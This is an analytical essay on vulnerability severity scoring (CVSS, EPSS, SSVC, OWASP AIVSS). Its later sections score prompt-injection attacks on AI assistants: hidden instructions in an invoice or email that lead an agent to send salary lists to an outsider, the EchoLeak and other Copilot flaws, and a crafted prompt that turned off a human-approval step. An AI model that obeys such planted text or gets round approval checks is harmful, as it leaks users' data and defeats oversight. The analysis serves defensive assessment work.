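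Published scores also vary by who assigns them. Hundreds of organisations, most of them software makers, can now assign CVE identifiers and publish their own scores, and the NVD often scores the same flaws. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the organisations' scores with the NVD's for 44,180 flaws that both had scored by January 2025. For each organisation, they counted how many of the eight metrics differed from the NVD's on each flaw and took the median. The median was at least one for 194 of the 266 organisations (73%). Among the twenty largest, Oracle agreed most closely with the NVD. VulDB, a commercial database, had a median of three.

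Their example of such differences involves a flaw in runC, a program that starts containers (the sealed compartments in which many companies run their software). The flaw let code inside a container take over the whole machine. The assessors agreed on six of the metrics that determine the score and disagreed on two.

| Assessor | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
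| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts both scored the vulnerability 7.7, but for opposite reasons. Red Hat considered the attack complex but open to anyone, while the analysts considered it simple but possible only for someone with full control inside the container. Identical scores can therefore hide disagreements that matter to defenders.

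Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A Linux distributor may turn on an extra protection by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in its version. In other cases the software maker knows details that the public description omits, and NVD analysts who lack information may assume the worst. Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD and six of the other organisations to explain differences. In the examples they worked through, the most common causes were missing detail and unequal information.

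But even a single organisation can rate similar flaws inconsistently. Microsoft had 159 groups of flaws in which the description, the type of weakness and the affected product all matched, and in 75 of these groups it rated the flaws differently. The flaws in a group may still differ in ways that a standard description doesn't mention, so at most 75 of the groups contain real inconsistencies.

Scoring may be becoming more consistent. For flaws recorded from February 2025 to March 2026, only 16% of organisations had a median of at least one difference, compared with 48% before. However, both figures include flaws that only one party scored, which were counted as agreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted only flaws with two scores, the earlier figure was 73%. The fall could therefore be partly because fewer flaws received a second score.

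Version 4.0 is also FIRST's reply to this criticism, and it rewrites the most disputed questions. It drops Scope and divides user interaction into passive and active, with most stored cross-site scripting given as an example of passive. The specification also states that a malicious document the victim has to open is a local attack. These changes address the right problems, but both studies used version 3, so they can't show whether assessors now agree more often.

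### Severe flaws that nobody attacks

Many organisations use CVSS to decide what to fix first. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% used it to set priorities and 56% to assess risk. Both uses work best if attackers tend to exploit the flaws with high scores.

Allodi and Massacci tested this in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), using a method that medical researchers had used to link smoking and lung cancer. They compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that attackers had left alone. Fixing flaws just because they had high CVSS scores reduced risk no more than picking flaws to fix at random. Published attack code was a much better guide, and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still. The study used CVSS version 2 scores, so the exact results may not carry over to later versions.

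Part of the problem is that attackers exploit very few of the flaws that researchers find. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 40,000 new flaws in 2025 and found that attackers had exploited 422 of them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirms attacks on 14 of them so far, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for all flaws in the first half of the year.

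Suppose that CVSS rates 40,000 out of 100,000 flaws High or Critical, and that attackers exploit 1,300 flaws, all of them in that group. Attackers would then exploit only 3.25% of the flaws with high ratings. A team that fixed all 40,000 would fix every exploited flaw, but it would spend more than 96% of its effort on flaws that nobody attacked.

The real figures could be higher or lower. VulnCheck can count only the attacks someone has noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. If defenders fix high-scoring flaws first, those flaws become less useful to attackers, and this would weaken the link between score and exploitation even if the scores were good.

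A more recent study, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski and colleagues, 2025), compared how CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own Exploitability Index rated 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's security updates. The systems ranked the flaws very differently. They assess different things, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is wrong, but an organisation's priorities will depend heavily on which one it picks.

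FIRST replies that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* makes this point a section heading. This is a good reply as a matter of definition, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people use the scores. Validity depends on use, and more than half of the survey's participants use CVSS to set priorities.

CVSS also separates severity from risk less cleanly than the reply suggests. The specification gives network attacks a higher severity because more people could carry them out, which is an argument about likelihood. Because the score already includes some of the likelihood, people may assume it covers the rest.

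### Scores without context

A base score rates a flaw in general, assuming a reasonable worst case. NVD supplies only base scores, so an organisation that wants a score for its own computers has to add the threat and environmental metrics itself.

Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server. CVSS version 3.1 scores it 9.8, which is rated Critical. If a company runs the software on a network with no internet connection, its analysts can change the attack vector from network to adjacent, which lowers the score to 8.8, rated High. Without that change, the company's server would have the same priority as one that faces the internet.

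In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, 55% of participants used at least one of the optional scores at work, which is more than critics imply when they say, as they often do, that hardly anyone makes such changes. 70% wanted to use them, which suggests that some employers or clients don't ask for the extra work. The participants were volunteers with an interest in CVSS, so use in the industry as a whole may be lower.

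The amount of work is a plausible reason. At five minutes each, assessing the 40,000 or more flaws published in 2025 would take over 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee. A large organisation runs a lot of the affected software, though none runs all of it, and has to revisit the threat metric whenever attackers change their behaviour.

If the threat metric is left blank, CVSS 4.0 scores the flaw as though attackers were already using it. This is cautious for a single flaw but unhelpful for ranking many, because if every flaw gets the worst-case value, the metric no longer separates those under attack from the rest.

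Spring and colleagues raised a related objection in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). Version 3.1 had no way to record that a flaw, such as one in a medical device, could injure someone. Version 4.0 lets the organisation mark a flaw that could predictably cause major injuries or deaths. This can raise the score, but only if someone fills in the environmental group, which contains the marking. The supplier can record a safety warning in another optional group, but that never changes the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* accordingly urges organisations to use the threat and environmental metrics, and proposes adding them in stages.

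### EPSS and SSVC

Two newer systems are designed for tasks that CVSS does badly. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model trained on records from sensors that detect attempted attacks across the internet. Its inputs include the age of the CVE entry, the software's maker, the type of weakness and whether anyone has published attack code.

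Unlike CVSS scores, probabilities can be added to estimate how many flaws attackers will exploit. If a company has 200 unfixed flaws and EPSS gives each a 1% probability, attackers somewhere should exploit about two of them within the month, provided the estimates are accurate on average. One can also check the estimates afterwards by counting how many of the flaws given a 1% probability were exploited.

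EPSS doesn't measure the harm an attack would do. It also covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a florist and an arms manufacturer would see the same number for the same flaw. It doesn't score weaknesses that have no CVE entry.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from CERT/CC, gives up on numbers altogether. Spring was among its developers. The assessor answers a few questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into an action. For an organisation deciding when to install a fix, the standard tree has four questions:

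1. Has anyone published attack code, or are attackers already using the flaw?
2. How open is the affected system to attackers: small, controlled or open?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. How badly would an attack affect people's safety and the organisation's work?

The first two questions have three possible answers each, the third has two and the fourth has four, so there are 72 combinations. Each leads to one of four actions: defer, fix on the normal schedule, fix ahead of schedule, or fix immediately. The organisation should fix a flaw immediately if attackers are using it, the system is open, the attack can be automated and the consequences are very serious. It can defer fixing a flaw at the other extreme.

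The renumbering problem can't arise in SSVC because it doesn't add or multiply anything. Anyone who disagrees with the action for a particular combination of answers can find that row and change it. But SSVC needs information that no public database can supply, such as what would happen to a particular hospital if a particular machine stopped working. Assessors can disagree about those answers too, and choosing the action for each row is as much a judgement as choosing a CVSS weight, although the judgement is easier to see.

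The two approaches are partly compatible. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, a page of the SSVC documentation, turns the classes of version 4.0 into a decision table that gives a rating such as Medium or High without a numerical score. The table keeps the part of CVSS that expert judgement supports best. It would also suit the participant in Wunder's survey who liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

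### Checks for another score

Anyone who proposes a new severity score can put it through the tests that CVSS has faced:

1. **Trace the weights.** Find the data or judgements behind each number in the formula, and see whether an outsider could derive the same numbers from them. If the weights record expert opinion, find out whose it was and how closely the formula matches it.
2. **Renumber the answers.** Try other weights, as with 0.45 for a local attack, and count how many pairs of flaws swap places.
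3. **Score the same cases twice.** Give several assessors the same descriptions, ask them again some months later, and report agreement for each question as well as for the total. If the new score takes a CVSS score as an input, start from the spread that the input already has.
4. **Compare the score with what its users expect of it.** If they will use it to set priorities, report what share of the cases with high scores attackers exploited.
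5. **Leave the optional questions blank.** See what the score assumes in their place and whether it still separates a well-protected system from an open one. Then find out how many assessors fill them in.

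## Scoring prompt injection with CVSS

An assessor can score the invoice attack on the office assistant with CVSS in a few minutes, but two careful assessors could put it in different severity bands. Published scores for real agents show similar disagreements.

### One invoice, eight scores

In the attack, the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the hidden paragraph in the invoice makes version B of the assistant send the salary lists to an outsider. The scores here and the published agent scores discussed below use CVSS version 3.1.

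Most of the answers are straightforward. The attack vector is network, and the outsider needs no privileges. The loss of confidentiality is high, because salary lists are sensitive even if they are a tiny part of the company's files. Availability is unaffected. Integrity is low if the assessor counts the message the assistant sent in the employee's name, but one who looks only for altered data could answer "none". The remaining three questions are harder.

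In CVSS version 3.1, attack complexity is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside her control. If an injected paragraph works 2% of the time, one assessor might rate the complexity high because the attacker can't make the model obey, while another might rate it low because she can easily send 50 such emails and will probably succeed at least once. CVSS doesn't specify a success rate at which the rating changes. If the supplier retrained the model and cut the rate from 20% to 2%, the rating might change from low to high, but a further cut to 0.02% would make no difference. In version 4.0, the assessor instead has to decide whether a model's randomness is one of the conditions that the attack requirements metric covers.

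The value for user interaction is also debatable. If visiting a web page counts, as it does for stored cross-site scripting, asking for a summary should probably count too. But the employee never opens the invoice and may not know it exists. If the assistant prepared its summary automatically every morning, the value would clearly be "none".

Scope depends on what the assessor counts as the vulnerable system. If that is only the assistant, and the file store is a separate system with its own access controls, the attack crosses a security boundary and Scope is Changed. If the vulnerable system also includes everything the assistant may read, Scope is Unchanged. Version 4.0 drops Scope, but the assessor still has to decide which components belong to the vulnerable system.

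The table shows the score for each combination of answers, with integrity at low.

| Attack complexity | Does asking for a summary count as user interaction? | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Low | Yes | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| High | No | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| High | Yes | 5.9 | 6.9 |

For the highest score, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The expression *I* in the impact formula is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.657, which gives an impact of 4.72 when the scope is changed. Adding exploitability and impact and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. For the lowest score, exploitability falls to 1.62 and impact to 4.22. Their sum is 5.84, which rounds up to 5.9.

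The same attack can therefore rate Medium, High or Critical. If the assessor sees no loss of integrity, the eight scores range from 5.3 to 8.6 instead.

Version A of the assistant needs a person to approve the outgoing message, so it certainly requires user interaction. If an assessor also marks user interaction as "required" for version B, both versions get the same score, even though B is more exposed. CVSS 4.0 can distinguish them because asking for a summary is passive interaction, while approving a draft is active.

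### Language models as assessors

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether existing vulnerability scores can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, training data poisoning and model theft.

They scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages grades out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating, as they applied it, grades fifteen factors, from the attacker's skill to the victim's loss of reputation.

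Most questions got nearly the same answer for every attack. The attack vector was network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had published attack code. DREAD's damage grade was almost always 7, 8 or 9. Among the CVSS questions, only attack complexity varied much within each type of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

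The total scores vary more than this conclusion suggests. The eight prompt injections have CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3, the same range as in the table for a single invoice. Two assessors scoring one attack could therefore differ as much as the eight attacks do. SSVC distinguishes the attacks less than CVSS does, since seven of the eight get the same recommendation of immediate action.

The larger weakness is that AI systems did the scoring. Mansour Bahar and Wazan judged that scoring 56 attacks on four systems by hand could take months or years, so they used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity. They averaged the three answers to each question, rounded the result and checked the reasoning themselves.

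This procedure could have reduced the variation the researchers were measuring, because averaging pulls unusual answers towards the middle. The models also tended to reuse values. GPT-4o at first gave two different jailbreaks identical OWASP grades, and changed several of them only after a request for distinct evaluations. The amount of variation therefore depended partly on how the researchers worded their requests. The models misread some questions too. Llama, for example, answered that jailbreaks require user interaction, on the grounds that the attacker interacts with the model, until the researchers corrected it.

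To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine older software flaws that already had official ratings. The CVSS answers fully matched the official ones for seven of the nine flaws, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. The agreement on CVSS is hard to interpret because the official scores had been public for years and could have been in the models' training data.

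Their statistics have problems too. For DREAD and the OWASP rating, they used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which needs a ratio scale, but grades out of 10 are ordinal. Adding 10 to every grade would keep the order and the gaps between grades but greatly reduce the coefficient.

Three of the published CVSS scores for jailbreaks also don't follow from the metric values listed beside them. The paper gives two of these attacks 7.2 and the third 5.4, but the version 3.1 formula gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7. Each corrected score puts the attack in a lower severity band.

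The study is therefore weak evidence that CVSS can't distinguish attacks on language models, but better evidence that assessors have little basis for answering several of the questions when nobody has specified a product. An assessor who knows only that a model follows planted text can't say which files an attacker would get. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates to future scores, including cumulative success over several attempts. That would help assessors rate attack complexity, provided they also report the attacker and the number of attempts.

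### EchoLeak and later Copilot entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE entry for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Copilot that Aim Labs had discovered. An attacker could send a user an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email when the user later asked an ordinary question, it would leak data to the attacker.

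Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (Critical), and the NVD scored it 7.5 (High). Their ratings, both recorded in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), agree on six of the eight metrics. Microsoft rated the scope as changed and the loss of integrity as low, while the NVD rated the scope as unchanged and found no loss of integrity. Using the NVD's rating for scope alone lowers Microsoft's score to 8.2, and using its rating for integrity as well lowers it to 7.5.

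Microsoft and the NVD both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, although the user had to ask Copilot something. If they had counted that question as user interaction, like a visit to a web page, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and the NVD's 6.5.

The two differences over EchoLeak are normal for Microsoft's products. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares the two organisations' answers for 40 flaws. The organisations agreed on 263 of 320 answers (82.2%), an average of 1.4 differences per flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that, for software in general, assessors differ most on attack complexity, user interaction and impact, which are also hard to score for prompt injection.

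A later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26133, resembles the invoice attack. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), hidden instructions in an email or file could change Copilot's summary and lead the user to do something harmful, as in a phishing attack. The table compares the published answers for this flaw with those for EchoLeak. The last row gives Mansour Bahar and Wazan's assessment of the indirect injection that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023.

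| Assessment | Attack complexity | User interaction | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, by Microsoft | Low | None | Changed | High | Low | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, by the NVD | Low | None | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Low | Required | Unchanged | High | Low | 7.1 |
| Greshake's injection, by Mansour Bahar and Wazan | High | Required | Unchanged | Low | High | 5.9 |

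The first and last rows have the same *I*, because swapping high and low between confidentiality and integrity doesn't change it. The whole 3.4-point gap comes from complexity, interaction and scope, the three questions on which assessors of the invoice could disagree. But some of the gap between the two Copilot flaws is justified, because a user who has to act on a misleading summary has a chance to notice something wrong, unlike a user whose data leaks silently.

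Other entries contain less information. On 7 August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot received two entries with the same type of weakness and the same description, "Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists one at 8.2 (*CVE-2025-53787*, 2025) and the other at 6.5 (*CVE-2025-53774*, 2025). The flaws may well differ in severity, but the description doesn't explain how.

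EchoLeak has also been hard to rate with other systems. For SSVC, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated its technical impact as partial at first and as total three days later, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The EPSS estimate of the probability of exploitation within 30 days rose from about 0.1% in early July 2025 to 7.2% in November 2026. But Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's entry records an official fix, so no customer can still be running the vulnerable version. The later estimate might reflect exploitation attempts, but it doesn't help customers decide what to fix.

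Such flaws are also hard to count. The CWE catalogue has a class for prompts built from unsafe input, but according to the guidance reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, indirect injection may belong to another class. Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under command injection and moved it in February 2026 to a broader injection class, so a search of the prompt class alone will miss it.

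### Microsoft's own severity rules

Software makers also grade flaws by their own rules. Microsoft (2023) extended its internal "bug bar" to cover flaws specific to AI. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do and whether the attack requires a user to act.

- If the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions for that user, with no user interaction, the flaw is Critical.
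- If the same attack needs some interaction, such as one or more clicks, the flaw is Important.

Content problems, such as hate speech or false information about elections, go through a separate process without severity ratings. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability.

Under these rules, the invoice attack is Critical against version B because the employee doesn't have to click anything. Against version A, it is Important if the salary lists are sent out by mail, because someone has to approve the draft. The rules therefore rank the two versions correctly in that case. They also agree with Microsoft's handling of real flaws. EchoLeak rates Critical on the CVSS scale, and STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists CVE-2026-26133 as Important, with user interaction required.

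Like SSVC, these rules avoid the renumbering problem. But they still depend on what counts as interaction, and examples based on clicks don't show whether typing a question counts. The two grades are also so broad that the theft of one email and the theft of a whole company's files can both be rated Critical.

The rules don't specify a success rate either, although Microsoft's staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. In December 2024, Microsoft paid people who reported Copilot flaws only if the flaws were rated Critical or Important and the reports included clear, reproducible steps. If an injection works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time. The same attack could still hijack several assistants if an outsider sent it to every employee of a large company.

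### What counts as one flaw?

CVSS scores one vulnerability at a time, and most of those vulnerabilities come from the CVE catalogue, which is designed for flaws that a developer can fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, tell organisations to give separate entries to flaws that can be fixed independently. Susceptibility to prompt injection is hard to separate this way because it is a general property of a model, shared by every agent that uses the model, and retraining may reduce it without eliminating it. The security company Zafran argues similarly in *No CVE, No Problem* that the same prompt can produce different outputs and that the cause may lie in the model, the tools, the data or the settings.

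NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model usually shouldn't have a CVE entry. An entry is useful if it helps people find and fix a particular weakness, but an entry saying that a model is open to hostile prompts would apply to every model. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes unsafe queries to the database, not in the database itself. It makes a possible exception for models deliberately sabotaged during training. The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which said that most problems arise in applications of models.

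Prompt injection is only partly comparable to SQL injection, because the application's developer can't fix the model's failure to separate instructions from data. But the developer can limit what the model can do when it follows injected instructions, and those limits are ordinary software that can have flaws like any other.

One such flaw was in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents. An entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* from August 2026 describes how a crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before it runs. The prompt used another tool to pass a setting that turned off the approval request. In the office assistant example, this would turn version A into version B. Release 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. An assessor can score it without estimating how easily prompts can manipulate the model in general, because the approval step should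 work regardless of what the model writes.

Microsoft found comparable flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. According to a Microsoft post that RedGem reproduces, the agent worked as designed when it chose a tool and passed text to it. The danger came from how the code then used the text, which let an injection run programs on the host machine.

These cases support scoring the route by which an attack does harm, but new routes keep appearing. After EchoLeak and the two BizChat flaws, GCVE (2025) recorded another Copilot flaw in October 2025 under the same title as EchoLeak. CVE-2026-26133 followed in March 2026. In June, *Copilot 'SearchLeak' Attack Allows 1* (Culafi, 2026) reported a three-stage attack that could silently take emails, meeting notes and files. Microsoft has patched that one too. Each fix evidently left other routes open, though this doesn't prove that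 Copilot is becoming less safe, since researchers may be looking harder.

The number of entries in such a series is open to dispute under the CVE rules. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, the number depends on whether there is a secure way to use the other product. If a language model can be used securely, each vulnerable agent gets its own entry; otherwise, one entry covers them all. Someone who thinks information-flow control makes a language model safe to use would therefore file many entries, while someone who thinks nothing does would file one. When in doubt, the rules favour separate entries.

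Filters that catch most injections also complicate the count of entries, because under the rules, getting past a defence known to be imperfect shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. If a supplier blocks hidden white text and an attacker succeeds with visible text, there may be no new entry. But if the block was an incomplete fix, the organisation may create a new entry or reuse the old one. The number of entries for an agent therefore depends partly on whether its supplier calls a change a fix or a filter.

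The score also depends on whether the assessor scores a single attack or the assistant's general susceptibility to injection. The highest score for the invoice attack that steals salary lists was 9.3. Scoring general susceptibility means considering the worst that any injected paragraph could do, including sending false bank details to the accounts department. That makes the integrity loss high and raises the top score to 10.0. Closing one leak route wouldn't lower this score as long as another equally harmful route remained.

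A supplier can use CVSS to decide how quickly to repair a known route if it publishes its answers along with the total. CVSS is much less useful to a company that wants to know how exposed its agent is, because a list of open CVE entries covers only the routes that someone has found and reported. If the company built the office assistant for its own staff, the assistant may have no entries of its own, because the CVE rules advise against entries for products that were never publicly available. Anyone with the employee's address could still try to hijack the assistant.

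## AIVSS, a severity score designed for agents

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds to it based on the agent's characteristics. OWASP justifies this with the example of a flaw that lets an attacker query a company's database. The flaw does limited damage in a reporting tool that only displays results, but it could do much more in an agent that can also interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

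AIVSS is still a draft. OWASP planned to develop version 0.5, from 2025, into version 1.0, but released version 0.8 first. Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. No later version appears to exist.

### Ten factors and two multipliers

The assessor first scores the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because assessors answer different questions in the two versions. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, giving each a 0, 0.5 or 1.

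| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Language for searches and questions | Language directly drives plans and tools |
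| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Can take on other roles while running |
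| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

Let *C* be the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the ten factors. The formula is

uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*.

The threat multiplier, *T*, is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor, *M*, is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. *T* defaults to 0.97 and *M* to 1.00. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and applies the CVSS severity bands, in which Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

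OWASP gives a good reason for setting the default threat multiplier so close to 1. Many attacks on agents are ordinary text that needs no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent that can generate and run code, and the agent infects the company's internal systems. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.4. The agent scores 1 on eight factors and 0.5 each on persistence and self-modification, so its factor sum is 9.0. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52, and the total of 9.92 rounds to 9.9.

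In the much milder goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the systems that monitor it. CVSS rates this flaw at 2.1 (Low), and the factor sum is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 (High).

OWASP treats an uplift this large as a sign that the risk comes mainly from the agent's set-up. It advises the developer to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools and memory before working on the flaw, and to use the factor scores to decide what to restrict. This advice is sensible for prompt injection, which developers may never fully eliminate, and plain CVSS scoring doesn't include it.

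### An average of the CVSS score and 10

The formula is easier to understand after some rearranging. Let *q* = (*F*/10) × *T*. Before mitigation, the score is

*C* + (10 − *C*)*q* = (1 − *q*)*C* + 10*q*,

which is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and 10. The weight on 10 depends only on the agent and the threat multiplier.

This gives each agent a minimum score of 10*q*, however minor the flaw. With the default multipliers and a factor sum of 7.5, *q* is about 0.73 and the minimum is 7.3. Every flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 or more is therefore rated High or Critical. Even a flaw with no impact, which CVSS scores at 0, would get 7.3 if entered in the formula.

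AIVSS also narrows the gaps between flaws' scores. In the same agent, flaws with CVSS scores of 5.0 and 9.0 get AIVSS scores of 8.6 and 9.7, so a four-point gap becomes about one point.

AIVSS adds the most points to the least severe flaws. With a factor sum of 7.5, a flaw that starts at 2.0 gains 5.8 points and one that starts at 9.0 gains 0.7. OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier", but multiplying scores by a fixed amount would add more to high scores than to low ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because any scale that stops at 10 leaves little room above a severe flaw. But the formula also gives every minor flaw in a capable agent a high score, even a spelling mistake in an error message, which stays harmless however many tools the agent has.

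The table shows OWASP's ten worked examples, in order of their CVSS scores.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
| Exploiting an agent that directs others | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
| Leftover administrator access | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
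| Impersonation with a deepfake | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
| False data at a water plant | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Missing logs | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

The CVSS scores cover all four bands. The AIVSS scores cover two, with seven examples Critical and three High.

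Only one pair in the table clearly changes order, although OWASP states that the method can "significantly reshuffle the rank order of findings". Failures that spread between agents move above the deepfake, with a score of 9.4 against 9.3. Both scores are in the Critical band, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal.

The order of flaws can change more when they are in different agents. A flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 gets an AIVSS score of 9.2 in an agent whose factor sum is 9, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 gets 8.4 in an agent whose factor sum is 2. Within one agent, however, flaws that share a factor sum and multipliers always keep their CVSS order, so a team that maintains a single agent would fix its flaws in much the same order with either score.

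### OWASP's advice on reading the scores

OWASP warns that the difference between 5.0 and 6.0 on its scale isn't the same as the difference between 9.0 and 10.0. Users should therefore not average scores, and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. They should still act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High.

The warning covers how people use a finished score, but the formula itself requires more than an ordinal scale. It subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which makes sense only if the gaps between CVSS scores have a fixed size. The evidence for CVSS supports using it to rank flaws but provides little information about the size of those gaps. Adding up the ten factors also assumes that every half-point step is worth the same.

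Reading by band also discards much of the information in the CVSS scores. Seven of the ten examples, with CVSS scores from 6.9 to 9.4, become equally urgent. Someone choosing which of the seven to fix first would have to go back to the CVSS scores, look at the individual factors, or rely on decimals that OWASP says to ignore.

### One word about mitigation

If the assessor rates the mitigation in the tool misuse example as strong, the score falls from 9.9 to 6.6, which is Medium. No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated High, even one that would let an attacker take over every system the agent can reach.

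For a flaw this severe, changing the agent lowers the score far less than the word "strong" does. If the developer removed all ten characteristics, bringing the factor sum from 9.0 to 0, the score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.4. The word "strong" lowers it by 3.3 points, so a supplier who wants a better score has more incentive to use that word than to redesign the agent.

The mitigation factor also multiplies the CVSS part of the total, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 can end up with an AIVSS score of 6.6, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor".

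OWASP counts a mitigation as strong only if it works under real operating conditions and someone has validated it. Without such evidence, the assessor should assume that there is no effective mitigation. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value based on agreement among the designers, and it plans to adjust the value as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

These conditions are reasonable for a draft, but they don't specify what counts as validation. AIVSS doesn't use measured attack success rates, so it doesn't set a maximum rate or specify the type of attacker or number of attempts. An assessor could have supported a claim of strong mitigation with the original papers on the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

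The office assistant shows another problem. Suppose the invoice attack has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.0 in both versions, and version B, which sends mail without approval, has a factor sum of 5.0. Its AIVSS score is then 7 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 8.5. In version A, a person approves outgoing mail, and an assessor could account for this in three ways:

| How the assessor counts approval in version A | Score |
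|---|---|
| Autonomy falls from 1 to 0.5 | 8.3 High |
| Mitigation is partial | 7.0 High |
| Both | 6.9 Medium |

All three methods score version B higher than version A, as a measure of exposure should. But the difference ranges from 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the rules don't specify which method to use. Under OWASP's advice on bands, the two versions are equally urgent when scored by either of the first two methods.

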